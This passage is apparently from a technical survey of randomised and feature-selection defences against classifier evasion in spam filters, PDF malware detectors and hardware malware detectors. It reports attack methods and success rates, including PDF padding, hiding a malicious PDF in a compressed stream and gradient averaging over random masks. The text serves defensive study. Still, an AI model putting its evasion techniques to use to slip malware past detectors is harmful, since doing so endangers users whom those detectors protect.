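Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the spammer's ideal message, x′ᵢ is its value in the altered message, and aᵢ is its importance to the spammer. Under this formula, replacing "money" with "cash" counts as large a change as deleting one word and adding an unrelated one. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable features and counted replacing one member of a group with another as a smaller change. This made evasion much easier, especially with large groups.

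Li and Vorobeychik then trained four types of classifier on between five and 1,000 word features from the Enron emails. Developers usually remove uninformative features to prevent a classifier from learning accidental patterns in the training data. But when simulated spammers could respond to the filter, the classifiers worked best with more features than in ordinary tests. Keeping more features increased the risk of learning accidental patterns, but left the spammer fewer words that the filter ignored.

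Random subsets can create the same weakness. Suppose a filter keeps each word with probability one half, and the spammer has four words with the same meaning. About 94% of the possible selections leave out at least one of the four. If the selection is fixed, the spammer can find a missing word with a few queries. If the filter draws a new selection for each message, the spammer can't know which words are missing, but may still find a word that none of the classifiers has learned to associate with spam.

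Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to treat a group of interchangeable words as one feature. The filter records whether a message contains any of these words, or how often they appear in total. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. A defender who also selects features at random should select whole groups, so that each classifier uses either all the synonyms or none of them.

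To group words, the defender has to know which ones are interchangeable. A group that is too broad loses useful distinctions. For example, a rule that groups words differing by one letter would put "free" and "tree" together. On the Enron emails, grouping often worked significantly better under attack than two existing filters based on game theory. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, another collection of emails, where even an ordinary support vector machine had a fairly low error rate.

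Their second remedy trains the filter against simulated spammers. It calculates how spammers would respond to the current filter, adds those responses to the training problem and repeats this until no new attacks appear. To make the calculation manageable, it groups similar spam messages and simulates one spammer for each group. This method had lower error rates than the alternatives on all three data sets in the study, and it kept more features when the spammers had more queries. In the main comparisons, however, spammers had only five or ten queries, while Lowd and Meek's attack needed thousands to find its good words. Li and Vorobeychik later extended the method in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* so that it could find an optimal filter in some general cases. The earlier version could stop at a filter that was only better than similar ones.

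### RESSAP and the contribution of randomness

In June 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues presented RESSAP, a general defence for classifiers that screen for malicious inputs, in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. The method combines feature subsets, noise in training and random selection. They did not test it on spam, but their experiments are still useful here because they removed each part of the method in turn.

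RESSAP starts with an existing classifier and scores each feature for importance and robustness. Importance is how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled between inputs. Robustness is high if adding a little random noise to the feature hardly changes accuracy. The sum of the two scores is the feature's resilience. RESSAP then ranks the features by each of the three measures and trains a set of classifiers on the top-ranked features, with noise added to the training data. For each decision, it picks about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their predicted probabilities.

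The feature subsets themselves are therefore not random. In the experiments, which used ten features and ten classifiers, the subsets range from one feature to all ten. The top feature in each ranking appears in every subset built from that ranking, so an attacker who changes it may affect many of the classifiers.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues generated 600 artificial data points, each with ten numerical features. They labelled each point by whether its distance from the origin was above or below the median. The attack uses only the predicted labels to search along different directions for the smallest change that makes a classifier accept a malicious input.

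| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| RESSAP without random classifier selection | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP without noise in training | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |

The full method reduced attack success by 67.5 percentage points, compared with 64.4 without random classifier selection. Random selection therefore added only 3.1 points, about 5% of the total reduction. This is close to the comparison that the two-classifier game requires, since the version without random selection presumably used all ten classifiers for every decision. Removing feature selection made a much bigger difference, although even then the attack failed almost half the time.

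The 3.1-percentage-point difference may also be partly due to chance. Half of the 600 data points were malicious, so if the researchers attacked all 300, the difference is about nine attacks. They gave no margin of error for it.

Random selection made more difference to the number of queries. The full version of RESSAP took more queries to evade than the ordinary classifier in 78.1% of cases, compared with 65.5% without random selection. But the attack finds the classifier's boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an accepted and a rejected input, so a single inconsistent answer can send the search in the wrong direction. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who repeats queries to average out the randomness.

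The artificial data leaves out much of what makes spam filtering difficult. The features have no synonyms, and the attacker doesn't have to keep a message readable. Each feature was generated independently, but words in real messages tend to occur together, so a filter that loses one word can often use another. The results don't include a separate false positive rate, so they don't show how much legitimate mail a filter of this kind would block. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not reflect real applications and that they haven't compared RESSAP with other classifiers designed to resist attacks.

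## PDF malware detectors: random subsets and deliberately chosen features

Classifiers trained on different features tend to disagree about inputs that are unlike their training data. A plain majority vote discards this disagreement. Some researchers studying PDF malware have tested whether it can reveal an attack. Others have chosen features that attackers find hard to change, instead of selecting features at random.

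### What a PDF classifier measures

A PDF file is a set of linked objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. Keywords mark what the objects do. For example, /JavaScript marks a script, and /OpenAction marks an action that runs when someone opens the file. Most malicious PDFs use a script to exploit a flaw in the program that displays them, but *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) also lists attacks that use malformed images, fonts and embedded programs. Harmless files contain many of the same keywords, so a keyword alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious.

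The PDFrate classifier uses 202 features. Some describe metadata, such as the length of the author's name, and others describe structure, such as the number of script objects. PDFrate searches the raw file for text patterns and doesn't interpret the document as a PDF reader would. Two other detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which paths of keywords lead to objects in the file. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when the file is opened.

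The PDF format makes it easy to add content. A program can update a file by appending new objects and a new table of their positions, leaving the old content in place. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that inserting pages from a harmless document can raise PDFrate's page count to the largest possible value and change many other counts. In *PDF-Malware* (2021), an attack that only added objects, to make malicious files look as full as normal ones, evaded a neural network more than 98% of the time. Removing content is harder because objects refer to one another, and deleting one can corrupt the file.

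### Reporting disagreement as "uncertain"

PDFrate is a random forest whose trees learn from random samples of the files as well as random subsets of the features. The file's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the usual rule flags any file that scores above 50%. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, added a third outcome, "uncertain", for scores between 25% and 75%. They measure the trees' agreement as

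A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

where v is the share of trees that vote "malicious". The agreement is 100% if all the trees vote the same way and 0% if they split evenly. A file is uncertain if its agreement is below 50%.

Suppose a forest has 100 trees, and 96 of them vote that a file is malicious. The agreement is 92%, so the forest flags the file. The attacker then adds pages and fonts from an ordinary document, which changes 58 of those votes. With only 38 malicious votes left, the file would pass under majority rule, but the agreement is now 24%, so the forest reports the file as uncertain. To get a "benign" rating, the attacker has to change at least 13 more votes, and the remaining trees probably rely on features that the padding didn't affect.

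Smutz and Stavrou explain that the trees disagree about a file unlike their training data because each tree has to extrapolate from its own features and examples. The trees mostly agree about files that resemble the training data. None of the first 25 trees in one forest did consistently well or badly across nine kinds of attack.

### How many files are uncertain

Smutz and Stavrou tested two versions of PDFrate on 100,000 documents from real web and email traffic. Antivirus scans months later identified 273 of the documents as malicious. One version was trained on Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 files, and the other on more than 100,000 files that a university collected and did not list publicly.

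| Version | Harmless files rated benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 98,076 (98.3%) | 1,611 (1.6%) | 40 (0.04%) |
| University | 99,217 (99.5%) | 455 (0.46%) | 55 (0.06%) |

They also repeated an attack by Šrndić and Laskov called Mimicus, which adds decoy keywords to unused space near the end of a malicious file. PDF readers ignore the decoys, but PDFrate counts them. Mimicus models its decoys on several harmless files and keeps the version that does best against the attacker's own copy of the classifier. The table shows the results against the Contagio version for 100 malicious files in each scenario.

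| What the attacker knows | Would pass a majority vote | Rated benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 | 96 |
| Features and type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 |

Most of the files that would have passed a majority vote therefore received the third outcome instead. Keeping the training data secret also helped, since an attacker who knew everything else got 7 files rated benign instead of 33.

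The downside depends on what the defender does with uncertain files. Blocking them all has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% of the votes to 25%, which would raise the university version's false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.51%. The new outcome is more useful if the defender can send uncertain files to a slower, more thorough check, such as the shadow server proposed for Anagram. On ordinary traffic, that check would mostly examine harmless files. All 455 uncertain files in the university version's results were harmless, because it flagged all 273 malicious ones with confidence.

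The defender can also use the uncertain files for retraining. When Smutz and Stavrou ran the Contagio version on 10,000 further documents, 200 scored above 25%. Adding those 200, correctly labelled, to the training data reduced the number of uncertain harmless files in the main test from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 182, and required labelling 50 times as many files. Both retrained versions gave 14 of the 273 malicious files scores just below 50%, so those files were caught only because they fell in the uncertain range.

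A wider range catches more attacks. The university version rated 7 of 100 Mimicus files benign when the range was 25–75%. It rated none benign at 10–90%, but the share of harmless files in the range rose from 0.46% to 1.27%.

### Attacks that win a clear benign majority

Mimicus was already designed to make files look as benign as possible, but it predates PDFrate's uncertain outcome. An adaptive attacker could keep changing a file until its score on a copy of the classifier fell below 25%.

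Smutz and Stavrou considered one efficient version of this attack impractical against random forests. Many attacks follow the slope of a classifier's score to find the most useful changes, but a forest's score changes in jumps, so there is no slope to follow. In the same year, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) presented two algorithms that don't need one. The first expresses the forest as an optimisation problem and finds the smallest change that alters its decision. The second is faster but doesn't guarantee the smallest change. Forests were very easy to evade in the paper's tests on handwritten digits. PDF files are harder to attack in this way, because the attacker also has to build a working file with the right feature values.

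An attacker can also start with a harmless file and hide malicious content in it, a method called reverse mimicry. Smutz and Stavrou tested three variants of this attack with 100 files each. The Contagio version rated 67% of the 300 files benign. The university version rated no files benign in two of the variants, but in the third it rated 81 benign and the other 19 uncertain.

The third variant put a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a harmless one. PDFrate didn't decompress that part, so its features described only the harmless document, and most trees classified the file as benign. More trees or different random subsets would not have helped. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF, both versions of PDFrate gave it a score of at least 97.6%. The remedy for this attack is therefore to unpack files before classifying them.

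### Random features or random training files

Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 support vector machines and varied the random features and the random training files separately to find out which matter more. They tested each ensemble on files that Šrndić and Laskov had created with their other attack, GD-KDE, to evade a single support vector machine.

Random samples of the training files made no difference, as the ensembles rated every attack file benign whatever the sample size. Random subsets of the features worked, but only at certain sizes. Each figure below is out of 100 files.

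| Share of features per classifier | Harmless files rated benign | Attacks caught, attacker knows features | Attacks caught, attacker also knows training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 | 1 |

"Caught" here includes files rated uncertain, which make up nearly all of the caught files. In a breakdown for the tuned ensemble, 199 of the 200 attack files received fewer than half of the votes, so a majority vote would have missed them. Random subsets protected this detector only because it could also rate files as uncertain.

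Subsets of 10% and 12.5% did almost equally well on harmless files, but the 12.5% subsets let nearly every attack through. A defender who tuned the ensemble only on ordinary files would have had no reason to prefer 10%. The attack targeted a single classifier, and Smutz and Stavrou didn't test an attack designed for the whole ensemble.

They found that disagreement could also reveal new kinds of malware. They trained a random forest on data from Drebin, a detector for malicious Android apps, and left out one malware family at a time. On average, the forest rated 75.2% of the missing family uncertain and 8.2% malicious, while Drebin's original classifier flagged 50.6%. The comparison favours the forest because it rated about 4.9% of harmless apps uncertain or malicious, while Drebin's false positive rate was 1%.

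### Choosing features by the cost of evasion

Random subsets treat all features alike, although some are much easier for an attacker to change than others. Zhang and colleagues instead selected features for both accuracy and security, because shrinking the feature set with only accuracy in mind can make a classifier easier to evade. For a set of features θ of a given size, their method maximises

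G(θ) + λS(θ)

Here G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and S is the average number of changes needed to get a malicious input past it. The defender chooses λ, the weight given to security. The method adds or removes one feature at a time. At each step, it trains a classifier for every candidate set, simulates attacks on it and keeps the set with the highest total. It divides S by the largest S among the candidate sets, so that λ weights S on the same scale at every step.

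As an invented example, suppose one candidate set gives 98% accuracy and takes four changes to evade, while another gives 97% accuracy and takes five. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 0.98 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 1.38, and the second scores 0.97 + 0.5 × 5/5 = 1.47. The method therefore chooses the second set, whereas ordinary selection would choose the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on spam with 500 word features and an attacker who could change up to 20 words. The method's detection rate was not significantly different from that of ordinary selection without an attack, and was always significantly higher under attack. But an attacker who knew the selected words and trained a substitute filter on only 500 messages could still evade the real filter almost every time by changing 20 words.

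In the PDF experiments, the features were counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. The new method again did better on average, but the results varied widely. When the attacker knew the classifier exactly, few of the differences were statistically significant. The method did significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 features when the attacker had only a substitute classifier and could add more than three keywords.

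The method improved security mainly by choosing keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add content cannot lower those counts. The same reasoning led Fleshman and colleagues to ban negative weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defender could select such keywords directly, without simulating attacks.

That shortcut would save a lot of computation. Reducing 114 features to 23 by removing one at a time means evaluating 6,279 candidate sets. Zhang and colleagues trained five classifiers per set to estimate its accuracy, for a total of 31,395 classifiers before any tuning. They also had to simulate attacks. However, the defender only has to do this work before putting the classifier into use.

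They also tested a measure of security that takes less computation, how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weight over the features. Across 200 classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed for evasion. The case for random subspaces in spam filters rests partly on spreading the weight, so this result weakens it. Evenness doesn't depend on the data, so a filter can have perfectly even weights and still be easy to evade if most spam scores only just above its threshold.

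### Features that malware needs

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. Other features may be common in malicious files but easy to change. A missing author name, for example, may only mean that the attacker didn't add one.

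To find the conserved features, the researchers deleted each object from a malicious PDF and ran the result in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they tried replacing the object with one from a harmless file instead. A feature counted as conserved for that PDF if both edits stopped the attack. They then combined the results from many files, dropping any feature that was dispensable at least three times as often as it was essential.

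Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Most involve scripts, but they also include /Pages, which doesn't indicate malware because ordinary documents have pages too. A standard statistical method that reduced SL2013 to eight features picked only three of the conserved ones. It had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved features.

Tong and colleagues tested the detectors against EvadeML, an attack that repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF at random. It uses the detector's scores to choose which versions to change further and a sandbox to check that they still work. Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors by repeatedly retraining them on successful attacks, as Li and Vorobeychik had done with spam filters.

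The attack used for retraining can be EvadeML itself or a simpler simulation that changes feature values directly. The simulation is much easier to run, but it can make changes that no real attacker could, such as deleting the script that carries out the attack. Tong and colleagues therefore also ran the simulation with the conserved features held fixed. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector, which they call its robustness.

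| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on EvadeML | 96% | 98% |
| Retrained on simulated changes | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained on simulated changes, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

Retraining on EvadeML looks like the safest choice for SL2013 when EvadeML is also the attack used in the test. Tong and colleagues then tried MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. The detectors retrained on EvadeML fell to 0% robustness in most cases, while those retrained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100% in every case. The researchers ran MalGAN on lists of feature values and didn't build the files, although an attacker could probably add the corresponding objects.

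Two further attacks showed that conserved features can be evaded. Reverse mimicry put scripts at unusual paths that SL2013 and Hidost didn't record, and got a sizeable share of its files past detectors that used only conserved features. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack on a version of PDFrate that records only whether each feature is present. The attack spelled keywords such as /JavaScript in a numerical code that PDF readers decode but PDFrate's text search missed. A detector that used only the four conserved features fell to 0% robustness, but one that used all 135 features and had been retrained with those four held fixed still had 98%.

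The full set of features therefore matters even if the defender knows which ones are essential, and it also improves ordinary accuracy. With only its eight conserved features, SL2013 missed 11% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 4%, which is far too high for most uses. The retrained detectors with all their features did much better, with areas under the ROC curve of more than 0.999 for SL2013 and about 0.998 for Hidost. But at the very low false positive rates where most defenders operate, they still detected slightly less malware than the originals.

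### What the defender has to know

Smutz and Stavrou's method requires the fewest assumptions about the attacker. The defender needs only features that some of the attacker's changes will leave intact and a reliable second check for uncertain files, and doesn't have to predict what those changes will be. Tuning did require knowledge of attacks, because Smutz and Stavrou found the right size for the random subsets only when they tested real ones.

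Zhang and colleagues' method requires a description of what the attacker can change. For PDF files, they assumed that attackers only add content, which was true of many attacks at the time. EvadeML violates this assumption by deleting objects and using a sandbox to check which deletions leave the malware working. The defender could allow deletions in the simulated attacks, but would then lose much of the benefit of choosing features whose values attackers can't reduce.

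To use conserved features, the defender has to know what the malware needs to work. Those needs change less often than the methods attackers use to disguise malware, but they can change. In Tong and colleagues' data, 14% of the malicious files didn't use JavaScript, so an attack through a malformed font, for example, might need none of the script features on their list. The choice of features can also matter a great deal. When Tong and colleagues held only the script-related features fixed, SL2013 reached 100% robustness against EvadeML, but Hidost reached only 53%.

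The researchers didn't compare the three approaches on the same attacks, so it is unclear which works best. A defender could combine them, but random subsets would often leave out the conserved features. If each classifier in an ensemble used a random 10% of SL2013's features, about 43% (0.9⁸) would have none of the eight conserved features. The defender could avoid this by giving every classifier the conserved features and choosing only the others at random.

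## Malware detectors that draw new features for each decision

The PDF detectors kept the same random subsets after training. Some malware detectors instead make a new random selection every time they classify a program. Random feature nullification selects which features a neural network receives, and RHMD, a detector built into a computer's processor, selects one of several complete models. Neither has a fixed mask or key that an attacker could recover through queries, but an attacker can still plan for the detector's average behaviour.

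### Random feature nullification

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, a different group from the one behind Anagram, proposed hiding a random part of every input from the network. The defence multiplies the input by a mask:

masked input = x ⊙ I

Here x is the list of the program's M feature values, I is the mask, a list of M zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position. The mask contains ⌈M × p⌉ zeros in random positions, where p is the masking rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For example, the features (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) give (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The third feature is present in the program, but the network receives a 0, as it would if the feature were absent.

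The network trains on masked inputs, so it learns to classify with some features missing. Each training example gets its own mask, and the masking rate varies slightly around a chosen average. When the network is in use, the rate stays at that average, but the masked positions are still random. This continued random masking is the main difference from dropout, a common training method that switches off random parts of a network during training but normally uses the whole network afterwards.

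The researchers tested the method on logs of what Windows programs did when they ran. Each of the 10,000 features recorded whether a particular event, or a sequence of up to three events (an n-gram), had occurred. They trained the network on 26,078 programs and tested it on another 6,000, half of them malicious.

The simulated attacker used the network's gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature would change the network's error. With a mask in place, the calculation becomes:

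gradient for x = gradient for the masked input ⊙ I

A hidden feature has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't tell how useful it would be to change. Wang, Guo and colleagues assumed that an attacker who doesn't know which mask the network will draw would draw one at random and choose the best changes for it. The network then draws its own mask, which hides some of those changes. At a masking rate of 80%, the attacker's mask leaves 2,000 of the 10,000 features visible, and the network's mask hides, on average, eight of every ten changes.

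The attacker could add up to ten events to each malicious program, such as loading extra system libraries, but couldn't remove any. In the table, resistance is the network's accuracy on the altered malware.

| Average masking rate | Accuracy without attack | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.2% | 36.5% |
| 30% | 93.9% | 38.6% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 51.4% |
| 70% | 93.1% | 54.0% |
| 80% | 93.1% | 62.3% |
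| 90% | 90.9% | 64.9% |

An ordinary network had an accuracy of 94.0% and a resistance of 30.0%. The researchers chose 80% masking as the best compromise because it doubled resistance while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The features must contain a lot of overlapping evidence, since the network can do without four fifths of them. The researchers didn't publish separate false positive rates.

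### An independent test

The method did much worse when Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared it with other defences. One of these was adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered malware correctly. The version they tested looks for the weights θ that solve

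min over θ of the average of [max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y)]

For a malicious program x, S(x) is the set of altered versions that still work, y is the correct label and L is the network's error. The inner step finds the altered version with the highest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Training repeats the two steps many times.

The table shows the share of malware that got past each network. The undefended network's figures match those for the smaller of the study's two data sets, which contains 398 Android apps described by 330 permissions.

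| Attack | No defence | Random feature nullification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 85.6% | 2.7% |
| Adds and removes features, partly at random | 96.1% | 51.0% | 25.5% |
| Removes random features that suggest malware | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Adds the features with the most helpful gradients | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Follows the gradient over several steps, then rounds | 100% | 13.7% | 7.8% |

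The first row shows that the network with nullification missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, so it was useless as a detector, even though nullification appears to cut evasion by almost half in the second row. Some attacks seemed to make malware easier to catch, which suggests that the results depended heavily on chance. Podschwadt and Takabi noted that the results varied a lot because of the random masks. The test set was also small, with about 100 apps (a quarter of 398), half of them malicious, so a single malicious app changes a result by about two percentage points.

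The smaller number of features may explain why accuracy collapsed here but not in the original study. If only a few of an app's permissions suggest malware, a mask can easily hide all of them. The defender can lower the masking rate, but then the mask will often miss the few features the attacker changed.

Adversarial training did better against most attacks, but it provided no protection when the attacker only removed features that suggest malware. Removing features is harder than adding them, because the attacker has to find another way to achieve the same malicious behaviour. Podschwadt and Takabi also warn that adversarial training works best against the kinds of attack used in training. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' study, a different version of adversarial training slightly lowered resistance, from 30.0% to 26.1%. Combining that version with nullification gave the best result in their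 test, 68.8%.

### Attacking the average over random masks

Wang, Guo and colleagues argued that the random mask makes it impossible to calculate the gradient an attacker needs. An attacker who knows the network can't calculate it for a mask that the network hasn't drawn yet, but can calculate it for any number of other masks and average the results:

average gradient = (1/K) × Σ gₖ ⊙ Iₖ

Here Iₖ is the k-th of K random masks, and gₖ is the gradient for the input under that mask. The attacker changes the feature whose average gradient most helps evasion, then draws new masks and repeats. If each mask hides 80% of the features, the chance that 30 masks all hide a given feature is only about 0.1%, so the attacker can compare almost all the features. This method is called expectation over transformation because the attacker plans for the expected (average) result of a random change to the input.

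The network's mask will still hide most of the attacker's changes, but it hides the evidence of malware at the same rate. In an invented example, a simple classifier adds up feature weights and flags any program that scores above 0. A malicious program has twelve features with a weight of 0.5 each, so it scores 6. The attacker adds ten features with a weight of −0.8 each, which lowers the score to −2. If the mask hides each feature independently with 80% probability, the altered program's average score is −0.4, and it passes on about 63% of random draws of the mask. With 20 added features, it passes on about 90%, so the attacker can compensate for the uncertainty the mask creates by making more changes.

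Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method in a study of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use, in some cases through randomness, and that attackers can get around such defences. Random feature nullification wasn't among the nine because it was published at a different conference a year earlier. But it was tested against an attacker who drew only one mask, so its resistance would probably be lower than the reported 62.3% against an attacker who averages over many masks.

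Averaging also changed how researchers test random defences. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), anyone who proposes one now has to check that it doesn't work merely by obscuring gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that many defences based on random noise stopped working once attackers used averaging, but argues that passing the standard checks doesn't prove a defence is sound. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a defence that transforms images at random and reports that averaging reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%.

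### RHMD: switching between hardware detectors

A hardware malware detector is part of a computer's processor and classifies programs as they run, using measurements that the processor can collect with little overhead. *RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that draws from a small pool of trained models and makes a decision after each window of, for example, 10,000 instructions. The detector uses three kinds of measurement: how often a program executes certain instructions, how far apart in memory its successive accesses are, and how often events such as jumps to another part of the program occur.

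The researchers first showed how to evade an ordinary detector. Their attacker has a machine with a similar detector, runs various programs on it and records the detector's decisions. The attacker then trains copies of the detector on these decisions, using different features and window lengths. The copy whose decisions match the original's most often reveals which features and window length the original uses. For a detector based on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, the best copies' decisions differed from the original's less than 1% of the time.

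To evade the detector, the attacker adds instructions that most strongly indicate a harmless program to the copy of the detector, and that don't change what the malware does. Adding one before every jump or other change in the program's flow was enough for most malware to evade detection, and slowed it by about 10%. Adding randomly chosen instructions didn't help.

Retraining on altered malware made the logistic regression detector worse at recognising unaltered malware. A neural network could learn to recognise both, but the attacker could copy and evade each new version, and after seven rounds the network could no longer separate malware from harmless programs.

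RHMD makes copying harder by switching at random between detectors. The largest version has six, one for each combination of the three kinds of measurement and two window lengths, and uses each equally often. Without an attack, its accuracy is the average of the six detectors' accuracies, so switching lowers accuracy by the difference between the best detector and that average. For example, switching between three detectors with accuracies of 92%, 88% and 84% would give 88%, four percentage points below the best. A version with three detectors increased the area of a simple processor by only 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%.

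### How well an attacker can copy RHMD

The argument for RHMD extends Vorobeychik and Li's result for two classifiers. Suppose the defender uses detector j with probability pⱼ, and detectors i and j disagree on a share Δᵢⱼ of inputs. An attacker who copies detector i perfectly still predicts the wrong decision whenever the defender uses another detector that disagrees with it. The lowest error from copying one detector is therefore

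min over i of Σ pⱼΔᵢⱼ, summed over all j other than i

Khasawneh and colleagues give an example of two detectors, used equally often, that are wrong on 20% and 10% of inputs. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 30% of inputs, so a perfect copy of either one fails to match the pair's output 15% of the time. For the pool of six detectors, they measured a copying error of about 25%.

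In the example, the defender's own average error is also 15%. As in Vorobeychik and Li's analysis, accurate detectors can't disagree often, so a defender who wants a high copying error has to use inaccurate ones. Khasawneh and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend simple, varied detectors. They regain some accuracy by averaging the decisions from several windows.

An attacker can also do better than copying one detector. Suppose the defender uses three detectors equally often, and each disagrees with the other two on a separate 10% of inputs. A copy of one detector mispredicts the defender's decision 13.3% of the time, but a copy of the three detectors' majority decision does so only 10% of the time. Khasawneh and colleagues argue that learning this more complex rule would take far more queries, so their limit applies to attackers who use the same simple kinds of model as the defender.

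Malware that can get past all of RHMD's detectors will evade it even if the attacker can't predict which one it will use, so a high copying error doesn't necessarily make evasion hard. In the main tests, instructions chosen with an inaccurate copy no longer hid the malware. But Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the individual detectors can evade RHMD, for example by dealing with them one at a time. This takes more inserted instructions, which slow the malware down further. The slowdown would probably matter most to malware that needs speed, such as programs that send spam in bulk.

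They left this attacker out of their main analysis but suggested a possible defence, continually redrawing the pool from a larger set of features and window lengths. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh later proposed a different kind of random hardware detector, which adds noise to the model's calculations.

### Repeated checks and repeated attempts

The usefulness of random switching also depends on how often the malware has to pass. Suppose a detector misses a malicious program with probability 0.3 on each draw, independently of the other draws. A program that must pass all of ten checks escapes with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. But an attacker who can submit a file ten times and needs it to pass only once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

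A hardware detector can benefit from repeated checks because it keeps monitoring a program as it runs. Khasawneh and colleagues recorded up to 15 million instructions per program, enough for 1,500 windows of 10,000 instructions. With an email attachment scanner, repetition helps the attacker, who can send the same file again. Blocking senders after one flagged file helps only if they can't easily get new accounts, because ten accounts with one attempt each give the attacker the same 97% chance as one account with ten attempts.

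The scanner could always draw the same features for the same file, for example by calculating the selection from the file's contents and a secret key. But an attacker who can add meaningless bytes to the file can get a new selection with each added byte.

Repeated checks also increase false alarms. If each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless program, about 9.6% of harmless programs fail at least one of ten checks. Requiring at least three alarms in ten checks would reduce false alarms to about 0.01%. The malicious program in the example would then escape about 0.16% of the time, far more often than when one alarm is enough. The defender would also have to let the program run for all ten checks, and malware that does its damage in the first window would have finished by then.

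These calculations use a constant 30% chance of a miss. In practice, the chance depends on how many of the detectors the malware can evade. The table shows the effect for a pool of six detectors, assuming that RHMD uses each equally often and that each always gives the same answer about the program.

| Detectors that miss the program | Passes one check | Passes ten checks in a row | Passes at least once in ten attempts |
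|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 0.000002% | 83.8% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 16.2% | over 99.9% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repeated checks are therefore powerful as long as at least a few detectors recognise the malware, but useless once it can evade them all.

### Protection against queries and against full knowledge

Research on image classifiers helps separate two possible benefits of randomness: confusing an attacker who can only send queries, and stopping one who knows the whole system. The exact figures from this research may not carry over to malware, because images are easier to alter than programs. Small pixel changes don't break an image.

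Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added random noise to a neural network's internal features. Many query attacks make a small change to the input, compare the network's score before and after, and keep the change if the score moved in the direction the attacker wants. If the noise affects the score more than the change does, the attacker may keep a change that hurts the attack or reject one that helps it.

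They tested this on the VGG19 network with a standard collection of small photographs. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 94.9%. The table shows the network's accuracy under one of the attacks, Square, which changes random square regions of the image.

| Defence and attack | Queries per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Noise, attacker sends each image once | 1,000 | 61.0% |
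| Noise, attacker sends each image once | 10,000 | 58.4% |
| Noise, attacker averages ten answers | 1,000 | 46.7% |
| Noise, attacker averages ten answers | 10,000 | 23.1% |

Allowing ten times as many queries made little difference by itself, but when the attacker used them to average out the noise, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 23.1%. Averaging ten answers reduces the typical size of the noise by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), so the attacker gets many more comparisons right. Withholding the scores didn't make the network safe either. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, reduced accuracy to 15.4% in a separate test with slightly more noise.

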